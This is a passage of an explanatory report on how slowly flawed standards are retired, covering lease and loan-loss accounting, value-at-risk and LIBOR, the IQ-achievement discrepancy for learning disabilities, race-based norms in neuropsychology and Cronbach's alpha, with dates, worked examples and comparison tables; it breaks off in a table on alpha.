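An accounting board must go through several steps to replace a rule it accepts is wrong. It votes to put the subject on its agenda, then usually publishes a discussion paper with its early views, followed by an exposure draft, which is the full text of the proposed rule. Anyone may comment on the draft, and the board reconsiders it in public meetings. If the board makes large changes, it publishes another draft. The members then vote on the text, and the board issues it with its reasons and a date from which companies must comply.

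The lease project went through every step, as dates from Grant Thornton and the NAR (the National Association of Realtors, an American property trade body) show:

| Step | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | July 2006 | 10 years from the first G4+1 report |
| Discussion paper | March 2009 | 2 years 8 months |
| First exposure draft | August 2010 | 1 year 5 months |
| Comments, reconsideration and second draft | May 2013 | 2 years 9 months |
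| Comments, reconsideration, vote and publication by FASB | February 2016 | 2 years 9 months |
| Transition for public companies | January 2019 | 2 years 11 months |

The boards originally aimed to finish by June 2011. Between the discussion paper and the first draft alone, they discussed 80 staff papers at 17 public meetings, and they then received 786 comment letters, according to IASB staff. The boards chose the three-year transition because most of those who commented on the second draft had said they needed that long, IAS Plus' *Leases* reports.

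The same procedure was much faster in the 1970s. FASB published its first discussion paper on leases in July 1974 and two drafts over the next two years, then issued the standard in November 1976. That took 28 months, compared with almost seven years from 2009 to 2016. Only one board had to agree in the 1970s, and the compromise standard left most leases off the balance sheet, so companies had less reason to fight it.

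### What held up the new rule

In 2005, SEC staff predicted that companies that designed their leases around the rule would resist a change, as would their advisers. They did, and the property industry joined them. The NAR argued that companies would sign shorter leases to keep the recorded debt small. Landlords borrow against their leases, so shorter leases would make it harder to finance buildings. In October 2010 the NAR and 24 other organisations asked the G20 governments to postpone the deadline. Sixty members of the House of Representatives wrote to the boards in May 2012 to ask for an economic study, and thirteen senators wrote in May 2013, two days before the second draft came out. That draft still put leases on the balance sheet. The lobbying didn't change the main decision, and its effect on the timetable is hard to separate from the effect of the boards' own changes of mind.

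Those changes were mostly about how to spread the cost of a lease over time. The boards agreed early on that the debt belonged on the balance sheet. If a lease is treated as a purchase on credit, the company should also record interest on the debt and depreciation on the asset. In the ten-year example, depreciation is 73.6 a year, and interest falls from 44.2 in the first year to 5.7 in the last. The total cost falls from 117.8 to 79.3, although the rent is always 100. Many companies objected to reporting higher costs in the early years. The 2013 draft allowed a level expense for some leases, but the IASB went back to a single method for all leases in its final standard. FASB kept the level expense of 100 for operating leases, so the project did not produce the common rule it was meant to.

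Companies also feared breaking the terms of their loans. Loan contracts often include covenants, such as a promise to keep debts below twice the company's equity. The company in the example would break that promise on the day the rule changed, even though its business had not changed. FASB answered that most lenders already added an estimate for leases, often larger than the amount the new rule would produce. FASB's vice chairman, James Kroeker, also pointed out in the Journal of Accountancy's *New FASB leases standard brings transparency to lessee balance sheets* (2016) that many contracts keep using the accounting rules in force when they were signed.

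The fear was partly justified. According to FASB's *Post-Implementation Review* (2025), a set of slides for a joint meeting of the boards, lenders needed a lot of time to work out how the rule affected their clients, and sometimes amended covenants and restructured loans.

Private companies got more time. FASB first planned for them to start in 2020, a year after public companies. It postponed the date in 2019 because many lacked the staff and software, and again in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the rule took effect for them in fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2021. Few started early, according to FASB's *Topic 842 Post-Implementation Review* (2024). Most began work in late 2022 or in 2023, shortly before they had to issue their first accounts under the new rule.

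### What the new rules kept, and what they cost

Both boards now require companies to record almost every lease longer than twelve months, but American companies must still classify each lease as finance or operating to decide how to report the expense. Deloitte's *FASB's New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet* lists the tests, which are close to the old ones. For example, a lease is a finance lease if it covers "the major part" of the asset's remaining life or if its payments amount to "substantially all" of the asset's value. The old thresholds of 75% and 90% are no longer compulsory, although FASB's guidance accepts them as a reasonable way to apply those words. A small change in rent can therefore still move a lease from one category to the other, which changes the pattern of expense but no longer hides the debt.

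FASB published its review of its leases standard in November 2025, after hearing from more than 1,600 people. It found that the standard had met its aim, but that both the initial and the continuing costs for companies that lease were "significantly higher" than it had expected. It had underestimated the costs mainly because companies told it before 2016 that their existing systems would cope, as Bramwell (2025) reports in *FASB Says Certain Costs of Leases Standard Were Significantly Higher Than Expected*. Many then had to search all their contracts for leases and buy new software. Board member Christine Botosan said at a meeting covered by CFO Dive that the board should give continuing costs more weight in future, since a company pays them for as long as the standard lasts.

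Investors are divided about the benefit. EL&F magazine's *FASB's Post-Implementation Review of ASC 842* (2025), from the leasing industry's trade association, claims that investors now rely on the reported debts instead of multiplying the annual rent by eight. But in FASB's own evidence, some analysts use the reported figure, others adjust it, and others have gone back to multiplying the rent by six to eight. That shortcut gives 600 to 800 for the ten-year lease at the start, reasonably close to 736, but it gives the same answer when only one payment is left and the company owes 94.

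The same magazine reports that companies have largely stopped designing leases to stay off the balance sheet. However, the new rule still lets them leave out leases of twelve months or less, and the recorded debt excludes payments that depend on use or sales. FASB member Joyce Joseph said that companies may be shortening their leases and making more of the rent variable. Some may have good business reasons, but both changes reduce the reported debt, and the property industry had predicted the shorter leases.

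The international standard has had a similar reception. In March 2026 the IASB noted that ongoing costs were higher than expected and began looking for ways to reduce them, according to Forvis Mazars' *Post-implementation review of IFRS 16* (2026). In July all twelve IASB members agreed that the standard was working as intended overall, according to the board's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* (2026).

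### Loan losses

Banks know that some of their loans will fail, and they charge enough interest to cover the losses. From 1975, however, American rules let a bank record a loss only when it had probably already happened and the bank could estimate its size. If a bank lent 1,000 to each of 100 people and expected two of them to repay nothing, it expected to lose 2,000, but under this "incurred loss" rule it recorded none of that loss on the day it made the loans. The rule was meant to stop banks from setting aside too much in good years and releasing it in bad years to make their profits look steady.

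In the 2008 financial crisis, banks recorded many of their losses late, when the losses were already large and the banks had little capital left to absorb them. In 2009 an advisory group set up by the two boards named this delay as one of the main weaknesses in accounting rules, and the G20 leaders asked for a change. FASB issued its replacement in June 2016. Under this rule, a bank records the losses it expects over a loan's whole life as soon as it makes the loan, so the bank in the example records 2,000 on the first day. The boards failed to agree here too. Until a borrower's risk rises significantly, the IASB's version, in force since 2018, counts only the losses expected from defaults in the next twelve months.

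The American rule also took effect in stages, in 2020 for large listed companies and in 2023 for everyone else. FASB had postponed the second group's date in the same 2019 update that gave private companies more time to apply the new lease rule. When the pandemic began, Congress let banks delay the loan-loss rule further, so some large banks could wait until the crisis had eased, even though the rule was designed for a crisis.

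Dated in the same way as the medical cases, the two rules compare as follows for the United States:

| Rule | Flaw date | Decision date | Effective date | Half-use date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating leases off the balance sheet | 1996 | February 2016 | 2019 for public companies, 2022 for private ones | 2019 for public companies, 2022 to 2023 for private ones |
| Loan losses recorded only once incurred | 2009 | June 2016 | 2020 for large listed companies, 2023 for others | Probably 2020, measured by the value of loans |

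Counting to the date when a replacement first became binding, the lease rule took 23 years to retire and the loan loss rule took 11. Most of the difference came from how each reform began. Standard setters had criticised the lease rule for ten years before they put it on the agenda, and they did so only after the Enron scandal and an order from Congress. The scandal was only loosely connected to leases, because Enron had hidden its debts mainly in separate companies. The loan loss rule was directly involved in the financial crisis, and the boards were working on a replacement within about a year. Once work had started, the gap was smaller, with FASB taking nearly ten years to write the lease standard and about seven to write the one for loan losses.

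## How did banks and regulators replace value-at-risk and LIBOR?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. An accounting board can set a date that binds every company under its authority, but the committee's standards take effect only when each country writes them into its own law. In 2016 the committee decided to replace a measure of trading risk called value-at-risk, but in December 2026 the largest American banks still use value-at-risk. In the same period regulators ended LIBOR, an interest rate that appeared in far more contracts, by announcing its end more than four years ahead.

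### What value-at-risk leaves out

Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank has only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a set period. If a bank's ten-day value-at-risk at 99% is $50 million, it should lose more than that in about one ten-day period in a hundred. The Basel Committee adopted the measure in its market risk rules of January 1996. Banks could calculate the figure with their own models, and had to hold capital of at least three times its average over the previous 60 trading days.

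Value-at-risk does not measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off. A bank that would lose $60 million in the worst 1% of cases can have the same value-at-risk as one that would lose $6 billion. The measure can also make a safer portfolio look riskier. Suppose a bank makes two loans to unrelated borrowers. Each loan has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing.

At the 95% level, the value-at-risk of one loan is 0, because the chance of any loss is only 4%, which is within the 5% allowed. For the pair, the chance that at least one loan fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the value-at-risk must be above 0. The chance of losing more than 100 is the chance that both fail, 0.16%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100.

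Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. For one loan, those cases consist of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, which gives an average of 80. For the pair, they consist of 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100:

(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) ÷ 5 = 103.2

| Measure at 95% | One loan of 100 | Two loans of 100 to different borrowers | One loan of 200 to a single borrower |
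|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

A bank that wants a low value-at-risk would therefore lend the whole 200 to one borrower, which is imprudent. Expected shortfall ranks the two options correctly.

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath published the general argument in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), which lists four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. Value-at-risk lacks one of them, which is that the risk of two positions held together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The four researchers had sketched the point in a trade magazine in 1997, but 1999 is the date to count from because the full proof appeared then.

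Defenders of value-at-risk reasonably argued that the measure never penalises diversification at the confidence levels banks use if gains and losses follow a bell curve, and that many ordinary trading portfolios come close enough to one. The defect matters for positions that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot, such as loans or options the bank has sold. In the years before 2007, banks filled their trading books with such positions, many of them securities built from mortgages.

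### From proof to decision

The losses of 2007 to 2009 showed that banks held far too little capital against their trading. The committee first responded in 2009 with a package known as Basel 2.5, which added extra charges for the risk of default and a second value-at-risk figure, which banks had to calculate as if markets were in a crisis. Capital went up, but value-at-risk kept its defect, so Basel 2.5 does not count as its retirement.

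In May 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. It lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. For losses that follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same at those levels (2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations), so the change would raise capital requirements mainly for portfolios with unusually large extreme losses. The committee adopted the new standard in January 2016. National officials then found technical problems with its calibration, and the committee published a final version in January 2019.

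Seventeen years passed between the proof that value-at-risk was flawed and the Basel Committee's decision to replace it. Unlike with the kilogram, a usable alternative was available for most of that time, because theorists had worked out the properties of expected shortfall by 2002. The committee started to reconsider value-at-risk only after a crisis had exposed its flaws.

### Ten years of postponements

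The committee first expected banks to use the new standard by the end of 2019. None of the main trading centres has met any of the dates since. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) recounts most of the delays in its introduction:

| Who postponed | When | New start date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | December 2017 | January 2022 | Problems with calibration |
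| Basel Committee | 2020 | January 2023 | Pandemic |
| European Union | July 2024 | January 2026 | No clear American timetable |
| United Kingdom | January 2025 | January 2027 | Uncertainty about other countries, competitiveness |
| European Union | June 2025 | January 2027 | Lack of progress elsewhere |
| United Kingdom, for banks' own models | Confirmed January 2026 | January 2028 | Time to compare with other trading centres |

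The rules were in force in Canada and Japan by mid-2024, but most of the world's large trading banks are American, British or from the EU.

The EU's law allowed the Commission to postpone the new rules by at most two years, and it had used both by June 2025. It then used a separate power in the same law to amend the requirements temporarily. Under the act of 4 June 2026, the new rules start on 1 January 2027, but until the end of 2029 a bank whose requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that brings it back to the old level. If the old rules require 100 and the new ones 130, the multiplier is 100 ÷ 130, or about 0.77, and the bank holds 100. If the new rules require only 90, the bank holds 90 without the multiplier.

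Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes this as a delay. AFME (2026), the banks' lobby group, welcomed it as a decision to implement the rules with an offset. Both descriptions are fair, but the act requires a bank that uses the multiplier to keep calculating and reporting its requirement under Basel 2.5 and to update the comparison every three months. European banks' capital requirements can therefore still depend on value-at-risk for three years after its official replacement. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to veto the act.

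Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), moved the whole Basel 3.1 package to January 2027 because it was unclear when other major countries would act, according to its final policy statement, *PS1/26* (2026). Banks that use their own models have another year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Basel 3.1* adds that they may keep using their old models for the positions concerned during 2027. The PRA did not open a consultation on the rules for new models until June 2026, and it describes those rules as the last piece of the package.

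American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that went further than the committee's standard and would have raised capital requirements considerably. Banks fought it, and the regulators withdrew it and issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) states that the new version would replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall because expected shortfall "better accounts for tail risk". The regulators set no start date and asked the public to suggest one, according to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

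Each country that postponed gave the others a reason to do the same. A bank in London, Paris or New York can offer the same trade to the same client, so a country that raises capital requirements first puts its own banks at a disadvantage. According to the European act, countries adopted the standard on the assumption that they would all apply it at about the same time. American regulators estimated that even their softened proposal would raise the measure of market risk at the largest bank holding companies from $453 billion to $546 billion, or by about 21%, although they expected other changes to offset this.

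### The replacement has faults of its own

Banks that move to expected shortfall will still have to calculate value-at-risk, because supervisors use it to check whether a bank's model works. This check, called back-testing, counts the days on which a bank loses more than its one-day value-at-risk. At the 99% level, an accurate model should produce two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. Under the 1996 rules, up to four such days had no consequence, five to nine raised the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more led supervisors to presume that the model was wrong.

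Even this count is a fairly weak test. With a correct model, a bank will still have five or more bad days in about 11% of years. A model whose figure is exceeded on 3% of days, three times as often as it should be, will still pass in about 13% of years. But the test only requires knowing whether each day's loss exceeded the figure, and anyone can repeat it.

Expected shortfall is harder to check than value-at-risk because it is an average of rare and extreme losses. The worst 2.5% of a year is about six trading days. Suppose a bank forecasts an expected shortfall of 10, and its six worst losses are 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The average is 8, so the forecast looks cautious. If the last loss is 30 instead of 9, the average is 11.5 and the forecast looks too low, although that one loss may have been bad luck.

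Value-at-risk forecasts can be scored so that a forecaster who reports the true figure gets the best average score. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting found that no such score exists for expected shortfall by itself. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later proved that one exists for the two measures together, so a supervisor can compare forecasts of expected shortfall if banks also report value-at-risk. The 2019 standard accordingly bases capital on expected shortfall but back-tests banks' models with value-at-risk at 97.5% and 99%.

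The new rules also set two tests for banks' models. A trading desk's model must predict daily profits close to those the bank's pricing systems produce, and enough real trades must support each price it uses. Prices that fail the second test incur an additional charge. According to the European Commission, desks fail the profit test even when their models may be sound, and banks see the charge for thinly traded prices as a key obstacle to building models. The June act therefore makes the profit test a monitoring exercise until the end of 2029 and lets a bank treat a price as usable after only two observations if it assumes the position would take longer to sell.

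*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that this relief has done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. The alternative is a standardised approach, in which a bank multiplies the sensitivity of its positions to each market price by weights set by regulators, without calculating value-at-risk or expected shortfall. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already have to follow the new rules, both chose this approach. Many banks may therefore replace value-at-risk with fixed weights, and expected shortfall, the measure that theorists recommended, may see little use.

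Diversification is a problem in the standardised approach too, because the approach adds up the charges for interest rates, shares, currencies and other kinds of risk as if the worst losses in all of them came together. Dealers want a new correlation setting that gives credit for spreading risk across these categories. In December 2026 the European Commission was likely to drop a rebate on the standardised approach from its permanent reforms, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026).

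### LIBOR: a rate made of estimates

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from each other. Lenders used it to set the interest on company loans, mortgages and bonds. It was used mostly in derivatives, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a rate. Contracts based on dollar LIBOR alone had a face value of about $200 trillion.

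Each morning a panel of banks submitted estimates for several currencies and loan lengths. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. One false estimate could still change the average, but its effect was limited. Suppose 16 banks submit estimates, so eight count, and one of those eight is 3.10%. If that bank instead submits a figure below everyone else's, its estimate falls into the discarded lowest quarter, and the highest estimate in that quarter, say 3.00%, moves into the average. The published rate drops by 0.10 ÷ 8 = 0.0125 percentage points. On a three-month contract with a face value of $10 billion, that is worth about $310,000.

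Banks had two motives to submit false LIBOR estimates. Their traders could profit from small movements in the rate, and in a crisis a high estimate suggested that other banks did not trust the submitter. In the spring of 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debts against default, and found that several banks were reporting suspiciously low rates. This was the first published analysis to show the defect, so the flaw date is 2008. In June 2012 Barclays admitted manipulation and paid British and American authorities about $450 million. Other banks followed, and their fines eventually totaled about $9 billion.

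The British government first tried to repair LIBOR. A review by the regulator Martin Wheatley in September 2012 led to a new administrator, fewer currencies and loan lengths, and criminal penalties for manipulation. However, banks had largely stopped lending to each other without collateral, so even honest submitters had few transactions on which to base an estimate. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, cited a rate published every working day for which about a dozen panel banks had made only fifteen suitable transactions in a year. He announced that the authority would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit estimates after the end of 2021.

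### Converting the old contracts

Many contracts that would outlast LIBOR provided only for a temporary gap in its publication. They required the parties to ask banks for quotes and, if that failed, to keep using the last published rate, which would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one for years. Replacing these terms in an American bond could require the consent of every holder.

American regulators and banks chose SOFR, the rate for borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds, as LIBOR's successor. It is calculated from actual transactions, which now total well over $1 trillion a day. SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR because the lender holds collateral, so replacing LIBOR with SOFR alone would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. To prevent this, the derivatives industry added a fixed amount equal to the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years.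 For three-month dollar LIBOR this came to 0.26161 percentage points, so a loan at LIBOR plus 2% became a loan at SOFR plus 2.26161%.

Derivatives users could sign a single industry protocol, in force from January 2021, that amended all their contracts with other signatories. Legislators dealt with contracts that were hard to amend. New York State passed a law in April 2021, and the US Congress followed in March 2022 with an act that moved contracts that lacked a workable substitute rate to SOFR plus the fixed amount. Britain and the EU gave their authorities comparable powers in 2021. The British law allowed the Financial Conduct Authority to order continued publication of a "synthetic" LIBOR, calculated from the new rates plus the fixed amount but published under the old name so that old contracts still worked.

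Most LIBOR rates ended after 31 December 2021. Regulators extended the main dollar rates to 30 June 2023 so that more old contracts could expire. The last synthetic dollar rates stopped in September 2024.

SOFR has a weakness that LIBOR lacked. When banks are in trouble, their borrowing costs rise, and LIBOR tended to rise with them. SOFR often falls in a crisis because investors rush into safe government debt, so a bank can pay more for its funds while earning less on its loans. Regional banks raised this objection before the change. Some companies published alternative rates that included bank risk, but few borrowers adopted them.

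### An end date against a start date

| Standard | Flaw date | Decision date | Effective date | Half-use date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk for bank capital | 1999 | January 2016 | By mid-2024 in Canada and Japan, due in 2027 in the EU and 2027 to 2028 in the UK, not yet set in the US | Not reached |
| LIBOR | 2008 | July 2017 | End of 2021 for most rates, June 2023 for the main dollar rates | Probably 2022 to 2023 |

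LIBOR took 13 years to retire for most currencies and 15 for the main dollar rates. Value-at-risk took about 25 years to retire in the first countries to replace it. It will have taken 28 years in the EU if the new rules start on time, and value-at-risk is still in use in the United States after 27 years.

The two decisions came eighteen months apart. Bailey announced when LIBOR would stop, so after 2021 a company that had done nothing would have had a contract that referred to a rate nobody published. The Basel Committee announced when expected shortfall should start, and a bank that does nothing about it continues under the old rules. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers struggle to get money and staff for a project without a deadline, so the missing American date makes this worse.

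Bailey could also make LIBOR's end date credible. Banks were staying on the panels largely because the regulator asked them to, and no other country could keep LIBOR going without them. The Basel Committee has no such control over value-at-risk, which any bank can calculate and any government can leave in its rules. Regulators did move the LIBOR date for the main dollar rates, but only once, and to another fixed date.

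Money also explains some of the difference. The fixed addition to SOFR was meant to leave neither side of a contract better off, which removed much of the reason to resist. Expected shortfall brings higher capital requirements for many trading banks, so they gain from each delay. Like the SOFR addition, the European multiplier cancels the cost of the change, but it requires banks to keep running the old calculation, whereas the SOFR addition is a fixed number that works without LIBOR.

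LIBOR's reformers were helped by an announced end date, a criminal scandal centred on the rate, and the near disappearance of the market it described. By contrast, the case against value-at-risk began as a mathematical proof, and the measure is still useful for back-testing.

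## How long have flawed psychological tests and scoring rules stayed in use?

Researchers have had good evidence since the 1990s that a common way of diagnosing learning disabilities does not pick out a distinct group of children, yet 39 US states and the District of Columbia still let schools use it.

### Diagnosing a disability by subtraction

A specific learning disability is a difficulty with reading, writing or mathematics that poor teaching, low general ability or another condition does not explain. Dyslexia is the best-known example. In 1977, federal regulations made a "severe discrepancy" between intellectual ability and achievement the main criterion for whether a child with such a difficulty qualified for special education. To measure the discrepancy, a psychologist compares the child's IQ score with the child's score on, for example, a reading test, and subtracts one from the other.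 Both tests normally have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of children score between 85 and 115.

*The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* puts the gap that schools usually require at 15 to 30 points. According to NASDSE, the association of state directors of special education, officials removed a formula from the draft regulations because it drew most of the concerns in the public comments. States then set their own cut-offs. Rodrigo, Harris and Stelitano (2025), in *Evaluation for Specific Learning Disabilities*, report that Hawaii requires 1.5 standard deviations (22.5 points) and Louisiana requires one (15 points). A child with an IQ of 105 and a reading score of 85 therefore counts as having a disability in Louisiana but not in Hawaii. Researchers who reviewed districts in a single state found 19 different formulas.

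Chance also affects the result, because both scores contain measurement error and the gap inherits both errors. Suppose the IQ test has a reliability of 0.95 and the reading test 0.90, where 1 would mean no error. The typical errors are then 3.4 and 4.7 points, and the typical error of the gap is:

√(3.4² + 4.7²) = 5.8

With a cut-off of 22.5, a child whose true gap is 26 will fall short about 27% of the time, and a child whose true gap is 19 will qualify equally often. The same child could qualify in March but not when retested in June.

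Simple subtraction also favours children with high IQs. If IQ and reading scores have a correlation of 0.6, children with an IQ of 130 have an average reading score of 118, so on average they have a 12-point gap without any reading difficulty. Children with an IQ of 80 have an average reading score of 88, and their reading must fall more than 30 points below that average to reach the cut-off.

Better tests and formulas could reduce these problems, but the method also assumes that poor readers with a gap have a different problem from poor readers without one. Two 1994 studies, one by Jack Fletcher and colleagues and the other by Keith Stanovich and Linda Siegel, found that the groups differed little in the skills most closely tied to learning to read, such as hearing the separate sounds in a word. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* cites two later meta-analyses, including one from 2002 that combined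 46 studies, that found considerable overlap between the groups. The groups also respond similarly to extra teaching.

The gap between a child's IQ and reading score is a poor guide to who needs help. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia* gives the example of two children who both have a reading score of 85 but have IQs of 110 and 99. A school using the gap might help only the child with the higher IQ, although both read equally badly and both would probably benefit. Schools also tend to wait until a child's reading has fallen far enough to produce the gap, and by then the best time for extra teaching has often passed.

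### From required to permitted

The most defensible date for when the flaw became known is 1994. Critics had attacked the reliability of using the gap between IQ and achievement scores since about 1979, but the 1994 finding that struggling readers with and without the gap are alike undermined the method's purpose. In 2002 a commission appointed by President George W. Bush recommended that schools stop relying on the gap, and a group of experts convened by the Department of Education reached a similar view. Congress changed the law in December 2004. Under regulations in force since October 2006, states must not require schools to use the gap and must let them use "response to intervention", in which a school gives a struggling child extra teaching and monitors whether the child catches up.

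Congress ended the requirement ten years after the evidence appeared, but it did not ban the method. The newest count is NCLD's *Policy Scan of SLD Eligibility Methods* (2026), for which staff at the National Center for Learning Disabilities, an advocacy group that opposes the gap, read the policies of all 50 states and the District of Columbia in January 2026:

| Policy on the IQ-achievement gap | Number of states (including DC) |
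|---|---|
| Permitted | 29 |
| Permitted but discouraged | 11 |
| Not mentioned | 4 |
| Prohibited, at least in part | 7 |

Two of the seven bans are partial. New York's covers only kindergarten to fourth grade, and Wisconsin's does not cover private schools or home schooling. Washington State will prohibit use of the gap in 2028. *Appropriate Identification of Children with Disabilities for IDEA Services* (Lai, Lipscomb and Johnson, 2024) reports that 11 states said they prohibited it in a federal survey for the 2019–20 school year. The survey relied on officials' answers and the NCLD's count on documents, so the difference does not mean that four states have since dropped their bans.

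School practice has changed less than the law. Thirteen years after the requirement ended, 86% of districts in the same survey still used the gap, 71% together with data on response to teaching and 15% without such data. The share using the gap without response data had fallen since 2008–09, so the reform did reduce the gap's weight in decisions.

Defenders of the gap point out that it is standardised and simple to calculate, and that it directly addresses the idea that a learning disability is unexpected. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia* also defends using it in research, where the aim is to study unexpected reading problems and nobody loses help as a result. The alternatives have faults too. A 2015 federal evaluation of response to intervention compared 146 schools that used it with 100 that did not. It found no improvement in reading, and in some grades the pupils who received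 extra teaching did worse. Supporters blame poor implementation, and the evaluation did not test how well the method identifies disabilities. Another alternative, which looks for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across many cognitive tests, costs about $2,000 or more per child and has little evidence behind it.

The professional definition has also been slow to change. Until 2025, the International Dyslexia Association's definition included the idea that dyslexia is unexpected given a person's other abilities. An advocate at the NCLD told Education Week (2025) that the association does not set policy but that the change could influence how schools identify students.

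### Race in the scoring of brain tests

Neuropsychologists test memory, attention and reasoning to check for brain damage or dementia. They compare each score with norms, the scores of healthy people of similar age and education. Healthy Black Americans score lower on average on many of these tests, largely because of differences in schooling and wealth. With a single set of norms, too many healthy Black people would be labeled impaired, so neuropsychologists began using separate norms by race, a rough stand-in much like the race term in the kidney equations. The best known are the "Heaton norms", named after the neuropsychologist Robert Heaton, whose group began publishing its tables in the early 1990s.

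Suppose the average healthy white person scores 50 on a test, the average healthy Black person scores 44, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10. A clinic compares patients with the average for their own race and counts anyone more than 1.5 standard deviations below it as impaired. A score of 33 is 1.7 standard deviations below the white average and 1.1 below the Black average, so the clinic would count a white patient with that score as impaired but not a Black patient. Adjusting for race prevents false alarms among healthy Black people, but it also misses more of those who are ill.

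In 2002 Jennifer Manly and colleagues compared older Black and white Americans with the same number of years of schooling. Most of the racial differences in test scores were no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for reading level, a sign of how good that schooling had been. Race had been a proxy for quality of schooling, which psychologists could measure directly, so 2002 is a reasonable date for when the flaw became known. WHYY's *NFL families seek to end 'race-norming' in $1B settlement* reports that Heaton's norms also drew their Black comparison group entirely from San Diego and had no category for people of mixed race.

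Clinicians could overrule the race-adjusted norms, but a compensation scheme tended to apply them mechanically. The National Football League (NFL) had agreed to pay retired players with brain diseases linked to concussions, and doctors could use the norms to assess dementia claims. By August 2020 the scheme had denied three quarters of dementia claims, according to WHYY's *Lawyers: NFL concussion awards discriminate against Black players*. That month two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued, arguing that they would have qualified had they been white. In a statement to Axios' *Fighting racial bias in NFL brain injury payouts* (2021), the NFL said the adjustments were meant to avoid diagnosing healthy people as impaired.

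Judge Anita Brody at first dismissed the players' suit because they had not opted out of the original settlement, CBS News reports, but in April 2021 she ordered the two sides back into negotiations. They agreed in October to remove race from the scoring, and Brody gave final approval on 4 March 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Settlement of Race-Norming Claims Gets Final Approval* (2022). The case took about eighteen months from lawsuit to approval.

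The scheme then rescored the tests of 646 Black men, and nearly half now qualified for benefits. The Associated Press's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports that 61 had early to moderate dementia, with average awards above $600,000, and that nearly 250 had milder dementia and could receive up to $35,000 of testing and treatment. The share would probably be lower among all Black former players, because these men had met the other requirements and were therefore the most likely to benefit.

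The agreement covered only the concussion scheme. The league's separate disability plans say they told their doctors in June 2021 to stop using race adjustments, but players had to sue again over older decisions. In a deal announced in May 2026, the plans promised to rescore non-white players' tests going back to 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026). A judge gave the deal preliminary approval within days. By late September, more than 100 former players had objected to a settlement with the disability plan, apparently this one, according to Florio's *More than 100 former players object to settlement of class action* (2026).

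The professional bodies responded after the players did. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) opposed using race in norms in November 2021, a month after the agreement. Its *Position Statement on Use of Race as a Factor in Neuropsychological Test* (2021) notes that "race" has no clear definition. In *A Joint Statement by the Sports Neuropsychology Society*, that society and the National Academy of Neuropsychology objected to the criticism, calling the label "race-based norms" erroneous because race is only one of several demographic adjustments.

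Researchers still disagree about what should replace race-based norms. *A world view* cites studies in which including race or ethnicity in norms made diagnosis more accurate. *Beyond the cut-off* accepts some adjustments, such as for literacy or quality of schooling, if clinicians explain them and researchers publish their effect on error rates. Removing race without adding better information would bring back the false alarms that the norms were meant to prevent. No rule on using these norms binds neuropsychologists in ordinary practice, and there seems to be no count of how many have stopped using them.

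### Cronbach's alpha

Psychologists usually measure a trait such as anxiety by adding up a person's answers to several questions. They want to know the reliability of the total, which is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, named after the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who popularised it in 1951. For a scale of *k* questions it is:

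α = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances ÷ variance of the total)

If three questions each have a variance of 1 and correlate with each other at 0.36, the variance of their total is the three variances plus twice each of the three correlations, or 3 + 6 × 0.36 = 5.16. Alpha is then 1.5 × (1 − 3 ÷ 5.16) = 0.63, which is below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.70.

Alpha equals the true reliability only if every question reflects the trait equally strongly and the questions share nothing else. Psychologists' questions rarely meet these conditions. Some reflect the trait better than others, which makes alpha too low, and some share wording, which can make it too high. Both errors appear in these invented scales:

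| Three-question scale | Alpha | True reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All questions correlate with the trait at 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
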